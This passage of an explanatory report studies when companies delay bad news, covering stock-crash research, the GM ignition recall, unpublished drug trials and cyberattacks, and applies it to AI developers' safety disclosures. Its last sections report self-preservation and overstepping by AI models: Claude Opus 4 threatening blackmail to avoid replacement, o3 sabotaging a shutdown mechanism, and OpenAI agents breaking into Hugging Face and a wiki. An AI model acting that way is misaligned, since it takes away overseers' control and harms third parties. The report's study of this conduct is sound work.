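| Factory fire | −9.9% | −18% | Yes | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Drug trials | −12.6% | −18% | Yes | 0 | 0 |

All three measures use only returns, so they can't distinguish the company that hoarded bad news from the one that had a fire. The crash-week test also flags the drug company, even though its returns are perfectly symmetrical. To avoid this, Andreou and colleagues use a stricter version of the test that ignores any year that also contains an equally extreme rise.

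The threshold for a crash depends on how volatile the company's shares usually are. An 8% fall would count as a crash at the prompt company but not at the drug company. Habib and colleagues suggest this as a reason several studies found, surprisingly, that large companies crash more often than small ones. Large companies' shares are usually steadier, so a smaller fall counts as a crash.

Researchers have also tried to measure the crash risk that investors perceive. Habib and colleagues describe a measure by Kim and Zhang that uses options, which are contracts whose value depends on the future share price. The measure is the gap between the volatility implied by the price of options that pay out only after a large fall and the volatility implied by the price of ordinary options. This gap widens when investors pay more to insure against a crash, and it was wider at companies with poorer financial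 reporting.

### Opaque accounts and crashes

In *Opaque Financial Reports, R-Square, and Crash Risk* (2008; journal publication 2009), Hutton, Marcus and Tehranian looked for concealment in company accounts. Their measure uses accruals, the entries that record income or costs at a different time from the cash. For example, a company that ships goods in December and is paid in March counts the sale as December income. Most accruals are routine. Discretionary accruals are the part that a statistical model of ordinary business does not predict, and managers can use them to make a bad year look better.

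Opacity in year t is the sum of the absolute size of discretionary accruals over three years:

Opacity(t) = |DA(t)| + |DA(t−1)| + |DA(t−2)|.

Large deviations in either direction count, on the reasoning that a company whose accruals keep departing from the model is probably managing its reported earnings. Hutton and colleagues found that opaque companies were more prone to crashes, as Jin and Myers's model predicts. They also found that these companies' shares moved more closely with the market, which suggested that less company news was reaching investors. Datta, Iskandar-Datta and Singh revisited this second result in *Opaque financial reports and R2* (2014) and could not fully support it.

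A later study, summarised by CFA Institute, looked at another accounting practice, earnings smoothing, in which managers use accruals to even out profits between periods. It covered 6,627 companies outside finance and utilities from 1993 to 2011. Managers may smooth earnings honestly, to signal the earnings they expect, but companies that smoothed more had higher crash risk in the following quarter. A rise of one standard deviation in smoothing went with a return 0.37 percentage points lower over that quarter. This is enough to matter to a large investor, but it is an average, so a shareholder can learn little from it about the chance of a sudden 18% fall.

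Hutton and colleagues reported that the link between opacity and crashes seemed to have faded after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on US companies' accounts. Using their own sample, Andreou and colleagues reproduced the original result for 1991 to 2005, but for 2003 to 2019 they found no statistically significant relation between opacity and crashes in the following year.

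The lack of a significant relation doesn't prove that there is none. For the later period, the estimates for opacity run from 0.012 to 0.026, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03. At the upper end of the plausible range, a rise of one standard deviation in opacity would raise the odds of a crash by about a tenth. With a fifth to a quarter of companies crashing in a typical year, that would add less than two percentage points to a company's chance of a crash. The data are therefore consistent with a small effect, but not with opacity being the main cause of crashes.

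The same is true of overinvestment, where managers hide trouble by continuing to fund projects that lose money. Andreou and colleagues found a significant relation between overinvestment and crashes in the long sample, from 1974 to 2019. But the estimate of about 0.05 means that a one-standard-deviation rise in overinvestment increases an average company's chance of a crash only from 14.7% to roughly 15.3%. In the later period, the effect is not distinguishable from zero.

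The hoarding explanation also fits poorly with the trend over time. Andreou and colleagues found that 5.5% of US listed companies had a crash week in 1950, close to what a bell curve implies, compared with 23% in 2019. Among companies with data on executive pay, the share rose from 17% in 2009 to 27% in 2019, while opacity fell by about 19% and overinvestment by about 24%. If every crash came from hoarding, more than a quarter of these companies would have released hoarded bad news in 2019 alone, which seems implausible.

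The hoarding explanation could still hold if managers have moved their concealment to places the opacity measure doesn't reach. Andreou and colleagues tested several other measures, including the estimated probability of a misstatement in the accounts and changes to real business decisions that managers make to hit earnings targets, and none changed the conclusion. Nor did the relation appear among companies with weak governance, where managers should find it easiest to hide things. But all these measures concern money, and a manager can conceal a failed safety test without touching the accounts, so this work gives little direct evidence either way about that kind of concealment.

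### Crashes without concealment

*The Nature of Stock Price Crash Risk* (Bhojraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) asks whether poor financial reporting is associated with crashes because managers hide bad news or because some businesses are harder to predict. A company that depends on drug trials or untested technology may have both poor financial reporting and sudden price falls even if its managers hide nothing.

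They propose three ways to tell these explanations apart. The first is to look at extreme rises as well as extreme falls. Hoarding should produce more crashes but not more booms, whereas an unpredictable business, like the drug company in the table, should produce more of both. The second is to separate crashes that happen alone from those that coincide with booms. The third is to account for what investors expected, since those who had already allowed for a risky business have a weaker claim that managers deceived them.

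Opacity is the only measure of financial reporting quality they examine that holds up in all of these tests and remains consistent with the hoarding of bad news. This partly supports Hutton and colleagues, but it casts doubt on much of the later research that used other measures. It is also in tension with Andreou and colleagues' finding that opacity stopped predicting crashes after 2002. The two results could both be right if the relation was real in the 1990s and then largely disappeared.

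The tests can miss deception if they treat every company with both a price jump and a crash as a case of ordinary uncertainty. If managers exaggerate good news in March and have to retract it in September, the price jumps and then crashes. Andreou and colleagues mention crash weeks that correct an earlier jump.

Investor disagreement could also explain crashes, even if managers conceal nothing. In Hong and Stein's model, pessimistic investors cannot bet against a share. *Testing Disagreement Models*, by Chang, Hsiao and colleagues, tested the disagreement explanation with a natural experiment. The US securities regulator moved companies onto EDGAR, its online filing system, in stages, so some companies' filings became easy to read before others' did. Joining EDGAR reduced disagreement among investors and also reduced crash risk, especially for shares that were hard to bet against.

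This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the regulator's timetable determined when each company joined. Hoarding could still play a part, because filings that anyone can read online may also attract more scrutiny, which makes it harder for managers to hide bad news. But the effect was larger among shares that were hard to bet against, which favours the disagreement theory because hoarding would not obviously produce that pattern.

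Habib and colleagues also describe a model by Cao, Coval and Hirshleifer in which a rise in price itself leads to a fall. Investors with good information buy while the price climbs. Less informed investors doubt what they are seeing and trade only once the price has dropped. As a result, large falls tend to follow long rises, and large rises tend to follow long falls. A crash after a boom in a fashionable industry would fit this model as well as it would fit the hoarding of bad news.

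The COVID-19 pandemic was a test of the hoarding explanation, because a crisis that threatened companies' survival should have forced those with opportunistic managers to disclose any bad news they had withheld. *The role of agency theory in stock price crashes* describes two indices of managerial opportunism, which combine many variables that earlier work had linked to hoarding. The indices had no significant relation to later crashes.

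### One incentive, opposite results

Another way to test for hoarding is to find managers with an unusually strong reason to hide bad news and see whether their companies' share prices crash more often. One such reason is fear for their careers. The University of Georgia's *Why CEOs delay sharing bad news* reports research in which chief executives delayed bad news because they worried about being fired, and delayed it less if they could expect enough severance pay. This motive is hard to measure, though. Kothari and colleagues used a company's financial distress as a sign that its managers feared for their jobs, but later researchers objected that distress reflects the company's prospects more than its executives' prospects.

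Chief executives also compete for better-paid jobs at other companies, a competition economists call a tournament. *Do external labour market incentives constrain bad news hoarding?* (Chowdhury, Hodgson and Pathan, 2020) measures the prize as the logarithm of the pay gap between a company's chief executive and the second-highest-paid chief executive among companies of similar size in the same industry, with the company's own chief executive's pay subtracted from the other's.

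Researchers noted that theory allowed two opposite predictions about chief executives who compete for jobs at other companies. These executives might hide bad news to look good to potential employers this year, or disclose it promptly to build a lasting reputation for honesty. In 16,763 company-years of US data from 1994 to 2015, a larger prize for winning this competition was associated with a lower risk of a stock-price crash. The researchers concluded that the competition discourages executives from withholding bad news.

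Kubick and Lockhart (2021), in *Industry tournament incentives and stock price crash risk*, found the opposite. Crash risk was significantly greater at companies whose chief executives had stronger incentives to move up, which Kubick and Lockhart took as a sign that these executives withhold more bad news. Different measures probably don't fully explain the conflict, because Chowdhury and colleagues modelled their measure of the prize partly on earlier work by the same two researchers.

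The small size of the effect may be part of the explanation. Chowdhury and colleagues report that a rise of one standard deviation in the prize lowers NCSKEW by 0.03, which they describe as 37.5% of its mean of 0.08. That percentage is large only because the mean is close to zero. In the samples that Andreou and colleagues used, the standard deviation of NCSKEW across company-years is about 0.67 to 0.69, so a change of 0.03 is less than a twentieth of a standard deviation. Modest differences in the sample or the control variables could plausibly reverse the sign of such a small effect. Chowdhury and colleagues also note that they study the skewness of returns, not actual crashes.

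Evidence on what managers disclosed should count for more than either result, but it also conflicts. Huang, Jiang and Xie found that chief executives with strong industry tournament incentives release positive news more often and negative news less often, which supports Kubick and Lockhart. But Chowdhury and colleagues found fewer sudden releases of bad news and less manipulation of accruals where these incentives were stronger. Their result held when they used a change in non-competition agreements, which restrict executives from leaving for competitors, as a natural experiment.

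Related studies mostly find that tournaments increase crash risk. *Tournament Incentives and Stock Price Crash Risk* measures the incentive to compete for promotion inside a company by the pay gap between the chief executive and other senior executives, and finds more crash risk where the gap is larger. The relation is stronger at opaque companies and at those that have underperformed repeatedly. *Industry Tournament Incentives and the U.S. Financial Systemic Risk* finds that a larger outside pay gap is associated with higher crash risk at financial institutions, which Chowdhury and colleagues left out of their sample. They also argue that reputation encourages candour, but research described on the CLS Blue Sky Blog found that the most able managers were slower to report bad news. Investors and lenders may tolerate the delay because such managers are hard to replace.

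Studies of political risk have produced a similar pair of results. Colak and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncratic political risk and bad news hoarding*, considered whether political risk would make managers hide bad news to calm investors, or avoid hiding it because they were under more scrutiny. They found that companies with more company-specific political risk had higher crash risk, and interpreted this as evidence of hoarding. *Policy uncertainty, bad news disclosure, and stock price crash risk* (2024) reports that economic policy uncertainty is associated with lower crash risk, especially at companies with high political risk. These findings don't strictly contradict each other, because policy uncertainty affects the whole economy, while Colak and colleagues isolated risks specific to one company.

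These disputes are hard to settle because the hoarding theory can explain either result. Researchers can say that an incentive made managers hide more bad news if crash risk rises, or less if it falls, so neither result gives the theory much support. Andreou and colleagues examined 94 papers on crash risk published in leading journals since 2009 and found that about 90% relied on theories that managers act in their own interest. Researchers have therefore tested hoarding against a serious alternative less often than the number of papers suggests.

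### Lawsuits and early warnings

Before Kothari and colleagues, disclosure researchers mostly studied why managers would volunteer bad news early, and their main explanation was fear of litigation. In the United States, shareholders often sue after a sharp fall in the share price, arguing that managers knowingly withheld bad news. A manager who warns investors early makes the eventual fall smaller and makes it harder for shareholders to claim that they had no warning.

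*Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (Skinner, 1994) found that when quarterly earnings were going to be much worse than expected, companies warned investors before the scheduled announcement about 25% of the time. For other earnings announcements, they disclosed something in advance less than 10% of the time. Consistent with this, Bao and colleagues found that companies facing a higher risk of litigation had a weaker tendency to withhold bad news.

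These results are compatible with managers hoarding bad news on average. The companies in Skinner's study still gave no early warning in about three quarters of the bad-news cases. More importantly, quarterly earnings come out on a known schedule, so a manager who stays silent gains a few weeks at most and then faces angry shareholders. That manager has more to lose and less to gain by waiting than one whose bad news might never come out.

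Most safety findings are closer to the second kind of news. Larch, the invented developer whose model emailed a supplier, had no scheduled date for disclosing the emails, and fear of a lawsuit from the supplier could even encourage it to stay silent. Skinner's evidence therefore applies best to findings that will soon become public anyway, such as evaluation results that a developer has promised to publish with a new model.

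### From listed companies to unlisted ones

The main evidence that managers of listed US companies tend to delay bad news comes from studies of disclosure itself, by Kothari and colleagues and by Bao and colleagues. Studies of share-price crashes add less than you would expect from how many there are. A crash alone is evidence that managers had hidden something, but probably only weak evidence.

These findings may not fully apply to listed AI developers. Most of the studies concern financial news, such as earnings and dividends, and investors can estimate fairly well how such news affects a company's value. They have much less experience pricing a report that a model broke out of a test environment. A serious safety finding may also barely move the share price of a company as large as Alphabet, Google's parent. Its managers could then withhold the finding for a year without causing a crash,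 so a steady share price is weak evidence that a company has been candid.

Researchers can't calculate any of the three measures for an unlisted developer because it has no weekly share price. Andreou and colleagues require at least 26 weekly returns in a fiscal year, so a newly listed company would also be missing from their data at first. Investors in an unlisted company may set a new price only when it raises money or when employees sell shares. Each new price reflects months of news at once, so the company's valuation can drop suddenly even if it told its investors everything on the day it happened.

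The usual crash test would not work on these occasional prices either. A large fall increases the standard deviation as well as the distance from the mean, and with n observations no value can lie more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean. With 11 observations the limit is 3.02, so even a company that lost nearly all its value would not reach the crash threshold of 3.09 standard deviations.

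Unlisted developers may withhold at least as much bad news as listed companies. Their managers may want to protect their jobs, their next round of funding or the value of their own shares, and fewer outside investors are watching them. But evidence about these developers has to come from the dates when they detected and published a finding.

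## How firms have timed news of unsafe cars, drugs and data breaches

News of an unsafe product, unlike earnings, has no fixed release date. The closest evidence for AI developers therefore comes from companies that had to decide when to announce faulty cars, disappointing drug trials and stolen data. In some of these cases, regulators, courts or security firms had records of what the company knew, so these cases are more informative than share prices alone.

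### Car makers that wait for someone else to go first

A car maker issues a recall when it offers to repair a safety defect in cars it has already sold. In *Hiding in the Herd*, Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues analysed 3,117 recalls over 48 years to find out whether one recall makes others more likely soon afterwards. They used a Hawkes process, a type of model that seismologists also use for aftershocks. In its general form, the expected number of recalls per day at time t is

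λ(t) = μ + Σ g(t − tᵢ),

where μ is the background rate and g is the extra rate that each earlier recall, at time tᵢ, adds until its effect fades.

Nobody can observe whether one recall was a response to another, so the model estimates the probability that it was. Suppose the background rate is one recall every 20 days, or 0.05 a day, and a recall two days ago raises today's rate by 0.15, to 0.20. A recall announced today then has a 0.15/0.20, or 75%, chance of being a response to the earlier one.

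The researchers found that 73% of recalls came in clusters. Clusters formed after 16 days without a recall and, on average, lasted 34 days and included one leading recall and 7.6 followers. These averages imply about 265 clusters covering roughly half of the 48 years, so recalls were about 2.6 times as frequent inside clusters as outside them. This difference is smaller than "73%" suggests, and some of it would appear even with random timing, because clusters are by definition periods with more recalls.

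Share prices give companies a reason to let a competitor announce a recall first. Leading recalls had a stock-market penalty up to 67% larger than following ones. If a follower lost 0.6% of its value, a leader might lose as much as 1%. The follower's advantage shrank as time passed after the leading recall, so a company with a defect to announce would do best to wait for a competitor's recall and then move quickly. The leader's penalty also grew with the time since the last cluster of recalls had ended, so the longer companies go without announcing recalls, the more reluctant they may become to go first.

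This pattern comes from companies following others and doesn't require any of them to build up a backlog of bad news. A competitor's recall seems to make disclosure less damaging, whereas in the clustering model of Acharya and colleagues, bad outside news makes silence less attractive.

Recall dates alone don't show when each company found its defect, though, so they cannot prove that the companies that followed had delayed their recalls. Several car makers may recall cars around the same time because they bought the same faulty part, or because a competitor's recall led them to check their own cars. Leading recalls may also hurt share prices more because they involve the most serious defects, and companies cannot postpone those recalls.

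### The General Motors ignition switch

The internal dates for one recall are public because General Motors (GM) admitted them in a settlement with the US Department of Justice (2015). GM had sold cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A knock from the driver's knee could switch off the engine and cut power to the airbags while the car was moving.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
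| Early 2002 | An engineer approves the switch although tests have found it too weak |
| July 2004 | A driver dies in a Saturn Ion after the airbags fail to open |
| June 2005 | GM acknowledges publicly that the engine can cut out, but denies that this is a safety concern |
| April 2006 | The same engineer orders a stronger switch for new cars and keeps the old part number |
| February 2007 | A police report on a fatal crash in Wisconsin links the switch to the airbags |
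| 22 May 2012 | GM staff test cars in a salvage yard and confirm that most of the older ones have weak switches |
| 29 April 2013 | A lawyer suing GM confronts the engineer with X-rays of the old and new switches |
| 5 November 2013 | The case enters GM's formal recall process |
| 31 January 2014 | GM's recall committee votes for a recall |
| 7 February 2014 | GM tells the regulator and the public |

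The length of GM's delay in disclosing the defect depends on when GM is considered to have detected it. The delay was about 12 years counting from the engineer's approval of the weak switch, nearly nine years from GM's public statement, and 20 months from the salvage-yard tests. Prosecutors counted from the spring of 2012, when certain employees knew that the switch could disable airbags.

Before then, different people at GM knew different facts about the defect. Two safety executives had reproduced the engine failure on a test drive in 2005, but the staff who reviewed the problem that summer apparently did not realise that it affected the airbags. Other employees tracked the crashes without knowing about the weak switch. Because the engineer had changed the part without announcing it, colleagues then struggled to work out why only older cars had the problem.

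Outsiders connected the ignition switch to the airbag failures five years before GM's investigators did. The Wisconsin police report made the link first, and Indiana University researchers reached the same conclusion in April 2007. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, asked GM about airbag failures that spring but did not find the cause. IndustryWeek's *US Auto Regulator Admits Failures in GM Ignition Switch Case* (2015) reports that NHTSA later admitted missing key clues but said GM had hidden information the agency needed.

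GM's classification of the fault also delayed the recall. Car makers had to report a defect within five working days of determining that it was related to safety. In 2005, GM's reviewers decided that an engine cutting out was not a safety problem, so they did not pursue it. They also rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. A manager kept the word "stall" out of a bulletin to dealers to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention.

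In 2012, staff handled the case "offline", outside the recall process, and only a committee of three vice-presidents could make the final decision. When a reporting deadline starts from a company's own decision, the company has a reason to avoid making one.

GM staff wanted to understand the defect fully, have enough parts ready and prepare answers for NHTSA and the press before announcing anything. These are familiar reasons to delay a full report, but GM could still have warned drivers to take heavy items off their key rings, as it had in 2005. Meanwhile, dealers sold about 800 used cars that had the faulty switch and GM's safety certification. In November 2013, GM told NHTSA that its recent recall decisions had taken an average of 13 days from the start of its formal process. The ignition switch had entered that process two days earlier, and GM took 87 days to reach a recall decision on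 it.

Lawsuits were a major reason the defect became public. After the plaintiffs' lawyer produced the X-rays, GM's outside lawyers warned that a jury would probably find the ignition switch defective, and GM settled the case for $5 million. In October 2013, the supplier sent documents proving that the switch had changed, and GM finally began the formal recall process.

The GM case comes closest to what the hoarding theory describes, since evidence and deaths built up for years before a large disclosure. GM first recalled about 700,000 cars, and the total passed 2 million by March. But the backlog came from one defect rather than from separate findings.

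GM acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have stopped the airbags from opening. IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) links at least 124 deaths to the faulty ignitions. On GM's count, only one death came between the spring of 2012 and the recall, so most came while GM had not recognised the danger or had classed the fault as harmless. Knowing concealment was still dangerous, as shown by the death of a 23-year-old man in Quebec in June 2013, when his 2007 Cobalt hit some trees and the driver's airbag failed to open. An earlier recall might have reached his car in time, although it might not have saved him.

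### Drug trials that doctors never read about

Drug companies have to register trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if they intend to use them to seek US approval. They then report the results to the agency using methods they fixed in advance. Publication in a medical journal is a separate step, and it is how most doctors hear about a trial. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA records with the journal publications for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants.

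| FDA's view of the result | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA's view | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Journals published 51 of the 74 trials, and 48 of those appeared successful. The FDA considered only 38 of the 74 successful. In the 11 articles that conflicted with the FDA's view, the drug had failed on the outcome the company had chosen in advance, and the article highlighted a different result that looked better. Nine of these articles left out the failed outcome.

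This selection made the drugs look about a third more effective than they were. Their average advantage over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's full set of trials. All 12 drugs still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues combined each drug's trials.

The companies and the FDA knew the results, but doctors and patients mostly did not. Nothing forced the results to be released on any particular day. The researchers had to collect the FDA's reviews, some from its website and some from colleagues who had made freedom-of-information requests. The FDA had approved half of the drugs by August 1996, more than 11 years before the comparison appeared.

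This is selective silence, which may never end in a burst of bad news. It works much as Dye's model predicts, because a reader who doesn't know that a trial took place has no reason to treat the lack of published results as a bad sign. The 11 conflicting articles are a different problem, since readers knew about the trials and still got the wrong impression.

The study is limited as evidence about companies hiding danger because it measured whether drugs worked, not whether they harmed people. Turner and colleagues also could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journal editors had rejected them. Editors' rejections probably cannot explain all of the selective reporting, though, because authors chose what to emphasise in the articles that swapped one outcome for another.

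Reporting later improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately published all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones, or 47% of the negative trials, compared with 11% for the older drugs. Trial registration may partly explain the improvement. Industry averages can hide large differences between products. Five of the six unpublished trials were of one drug, vilazodone, while the two newest drugs had no unpublished trials.

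### Cyberattacks that outsiders revealed

A company may know about a cyberattack for weeks before its customers or investors do. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading at companies that withheld attacks, which suggests that some managers knew what they were hiding and expected the news to affect the share price. Managers were less likely to trade this way where state law clearly required the company to report the attack.

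An earlier study by the same researchers covered 276 cyberattacks on listed US companies between 2010 and 2015. They counted an attack as withheld if an outsider discovered it after the company had known about it for at least two days without disclosing it. For example, the US retailer Target confirmed the theft of data from 40 million payment cards about three weeks after the breach, once third parties had discovered it. Of the other attacks, the companies disclosed 143 themselves and treated 86 as immaterial, meaning too minor for a reasonable investor to consider important.

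| | Attacks | Average share-price change by three trading days after the news | Average change by 30 trading days after the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed by the company | 143 | −0.33% | −0.72% |
| Withheld, then revealed by outsiders | 47 | −1.47% | −3.56% |

These changes exclude movements in the overall market, and the fall of 0.33% is too small to distinguish from zero.

Share prices probably fell further after attacks that companies had withheld partly because those attacks were worse. Where companies estimated the damage, it averaged 1.81% of market value for withheld attacks and 0.62% for disclosed ones, although there were only 32 estimates. The evidence that investors also punish concealment is mixed. Share prices still fell further after withheld attacks in a regression that controlled for the damage, but this difference disappeared in a test based on differences between states'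 reporting laws.

Delay seemed to matter mainly when outsiders broke the news. The 20 companies that disclosed an attack themselves after waiting at least two weeks did no worse than those that disclosed sooner. When outsiders revealed an attack, the average fall over 30 trading days was 4.83% if the company had known for more than two weeks and 1.30% if it had known for less. The groups are small, but a manager might reasonably conclude from these results that waiting is safe as long as nobody else finds out.

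The researchers used Dye's model to estimate how suspicious investors must be before a company discloses. The largest loss that a company will disclose equals the probability that a silent company is hiding an attack, multiplied by the average loss from hidden attacks. If disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and this threshold, the threshold is twice their average, so

probability = (2 × 0.72) ÷ 3.56 ≈ 40%.

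By this estimate, companies disclose an attack only when investors think there is about a 40% chance that they are hiding one. That threshold could be as low as 20% without the assumption of an even spread, and it rises to 69% using the companies' own damage estimates. But investors rarely have reason to put the chance at even 20%, so the researchers concluded that companies rarely disclose cyberattacks voluntarily.

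That conclusion can hold even though companies disclosed three times as many attacks in the sample as they withheld, because the sample includes only attacks that eventually became public and leaves out any that stayed hidden. Withholding an attack is again selective silence, but there is usually no backlog to release, because when hidden attacks come out, customers, card companies or the hackers themselves reveal them one at a time.

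### What carries over to AI developers

The drug trials are the closest match for safety evaluations. A developer can run a test that no outsider knows about and omit it from the system card, or publish it but emphasize a more flattering measure. But Turner and colleagues could count the missing trials only because the FDA had a full list, with each trial's main outcome fixed in advance. Outsiders generally have no such list for AI evaluations, so omissions are harder to detect. Without an agreed main outcome, it is also harder to tell a misleading choice of measure from a reasonable one.

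Incidents that affect other organisations are more like cyberattacks. If a model breaks into a company's systems, that company may discover it and tell the press, so the developer risks losing control of the news. Misbehaviour confined to the developer's own network has no outside victim to reveal it, and is more like the early tests of GM's switch, which outsiders could learn about only from employees or through an investigation or lawsuit.

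As at GM, the way an AI developer classifies an event internally can determine whether it must report the event. Knowledge of the event can also be scattered across the developer's engineering, security and legal teams, as it was at GM, although model transcripts should make it easier to piece together.

The recall results apply less well to AI developers. There are too few frontier developers to produce many clusters of eight or nine announcements, and a developer without listed shares faces no daily stock-market penalty for announcing first. It might still prefer to let a competitor take the initial criticism from customers and regulators.

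An AI model can also be quicker to fix than a car. A faulty car stays dangerous until its owner takes it to a dealer, but a developer can often withdraw or change a model on its own servers within hours. After that, the developer's silence poses less danger to its own customers than GM's silence did to drivers. But silence can still leave other developers unaware that their models have the same fault, and a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

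## What AI developers gain and lose by waiting

AI developers that find a safety problem tend to have several motives for delaying disclosure, as General Motors staff did, and outsiders can rarely tell which one was decisive. Direct evidence supports some of these motives, while others are only plausible.

### Share sales and stock-market listings

Suppose investors value a developer at $100 billion but would value it at $90 billion if they knew about an unpublished safety finding. The developer plans to raise $10 billion by issuing new shares. If it publishes first, the new investors get 10% of the company. If it waits until the sale has closed, they get only 9.1%, and their stake is worth $9.1 billion once the finding comes out. The earlier owners gain about $0.9 billion by waiting. Employees who sell $10 billion of their own shares before the news would gain $1 billion. This motive to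 wait ends when the sale closes, unless the company is planning another sale. However, the buyers then have a reason to sue.

A stock-market listing raises the financial stakes of disclosing a negative safety finding. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that a listing could value OpenAI at $1 trillion. A finding that cut that valuation by 1% would cost the company's owners $10 billion on paper. On 11 September 2026, Altman, the chief executive, ruled out a listing that year, saying it would be an ill-advised moment "given everything happening with safety". Seven weeks earlier, OpenAI had admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

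Safety was probably not the only reason. The New York Times had reported in June, before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was leaning towards listing in 2027. A top consideration then was the listing of SpaceX, which also develops AI. SpaceX raised $85 billion, but its shares tumbled soon after an initial jump. Markets were also unsettled. Safety concerns may therefore have settled a decision that OpenAI was already close to making.

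Ma reports no link between the planned listing and the timing of OpenAI's safety disclosures, so it is conjecture that OpenAI withheld findings to protect its listing. Staying unlisted could make a company more or less candid. It removes the pressure to protect an offer price, and Altman argued that OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest. But it also postpones the reporting duties of a listed company. Anthropic, by contrast, filed to go public in October.

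### Product launches

A developer may also want to keep bad news away from a launch. OpenAI unveiled its Astra model in the same week that Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) revealed the wiki incident, which company officials had reportedly known about for weeks. However, insiders told Reuters that the company had stayed silent because executives were dealing with the fallout from Hugging Face.

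AI companies sometimes release good news before bad. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an OpenAI post describing unwanted behaviour by an internal model. About two months before that post, OpenAI had announced that the same model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. This resembles the pattern that Kothari and colleagues found in share prices, but OpenAI did not necessarily wait two months to disclose the behaviour, which may have appeared only after the announcement.

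A competitor's launch could lead a developer to delay disclosing a negative safety finding, because customers might switch to the new product, or to disclose it that same week, because fewer people would notice. These motives are also conjecture.

### Lawsuits and legislation

The response to the Hugging Face breach is further evidence that disclosure carries legal risks. After the breach became public, 15 states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence, and The Next Web reports that California's attorney general was investigating. OpenAI could not have avoided this scrutiny for long by staying silent, since Hugging Face had already announced the breach. But a manager with a finding that nobody else knew about could conclude that it is safer not to disclose it.

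Fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from investigating as well as from publishing. Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of agent activity, and that others in the company, including legal advisers, resisted. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. If the four people are right, legal risk can delay both the detection of safety problems and their disclosure.

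Pending legislation gives a developer a reason to withhold examples of safety failures from lawmakers. After the Hugging Face breach, members of Congress Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). A full answer might have strengthened the case for binding rules, but refusing to answer probably strengthened it more. When the wiki incident became public, Ryan promised hearings if his party won the House, and a New York legislator asked whether the episode proved the need for mandatory reporting.

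If a developer's disclosure leads to a stricter law, that law would also bind its competitors, so the developer would lose little ground to them. It may gain by publishing early if lawmakers copy its approach. An OpenAI research lead told Fried and Sabin that the company hoped its voluntary reports would inform shared standards and regulations.

### The reaction to Claude Opus 4

Developers may also fear that publishing bad results will attract more criticism than saying nothing. Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is a useful test case. The 120-page system card described a fictional scenario in which the model worked for a company and learned from its emails that a newer system was about to replace it, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. When testers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences, it frequently threatened to expose the affair if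 it was shut down. In another test, it reported its users to the authorities for unethical conduct.

*When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) describes a social media backlash against Anthropic and headlines announcing that its model "will scheme". Some people said the results would make users distrust both the model and the company. Goldman thought other developers would probably share less to avoid the same treatment.

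Withholding or delaying safety information had also drawn criticism. In April 2025, critics objected when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. OpenAI said the card was unnecessary because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its card weeks later, and a governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome". These complaints seem to have received less attention than the blackmail headlines, so the company that disclosed its findings probably did suffer more. This is only an impression, because Goldman did not count articles or lost customers.

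The evidence that candour makes competitors more secretive is weaker. The missing and late cards came before the Opus 4 backlash, so it cannot have caused them. OpenAI launched a public page of safety test results in the same month as the backlash, and in September 2026 it published six misalignment reports.

Staying silent also gave developers little protection once a model was on the market. Days after the Opus 4 release, the outside firm Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Anyone with access to a released model can run such tests and publish the results without the developer's explanation.

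Disclosing the Opus 4 results also carried fairly little risk for Anthropic. The results came from an invented scenario in which nobody was hurt, and the company could announce stricter safeguards at the same time. A developer that admits to an incident with real victims should expect a worse reaction.

### Research question or security incident

OpenAI said it did not announce the wiki incident because it had historically "treated misalignment largely as a research question", to be communicated in publications such as system cards, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). But it treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, which set off a conventional response process, and it disclosed its role the day after discovering it.

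Researchers can publish when they think the work is ready, but after a serious security breach a company has people to notify and, under the EU code, five days to tell the authorities. Whether a finding is classified as research or as a breach can therefore determine whether anyone at the company has to decide about disclosure at all. A manager who would rather not publish can simply agree that the finding is research, without having to forbid publication. GM's classification of the ignition fault had a similar effect.

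A developer can be sincere in labeling an incident as research. The Next Web considers OpenAI's distinction real, because only the Hugging Face breach had security consequences for a third party. But OpenAI acknowledged that in 2026 misalignment had begun to have new kinds of real-world impact, and the wiki incident was already hard to describe as pure research, since the agents wrote pages on somebody else's website and its moderator had to delete them.

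A formal procedure doesn't remove this incentive. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out a process for critical safety incidents, from triage to external reporting, but the process starts only if someone recognises an event as such an incident. The company's newer scheme for misalignment allows more time for complex cases involving other organisations, so the incidents that matter most to outsiders may be disclosed last.

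### Leaks, third parties and customers

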